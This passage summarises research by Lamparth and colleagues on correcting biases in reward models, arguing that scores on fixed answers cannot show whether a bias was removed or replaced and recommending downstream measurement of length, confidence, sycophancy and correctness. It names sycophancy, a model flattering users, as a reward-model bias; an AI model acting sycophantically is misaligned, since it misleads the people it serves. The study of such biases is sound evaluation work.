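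Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is impossible to determine from scores on a fixed set of answers whether such a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed and not replaced with another.
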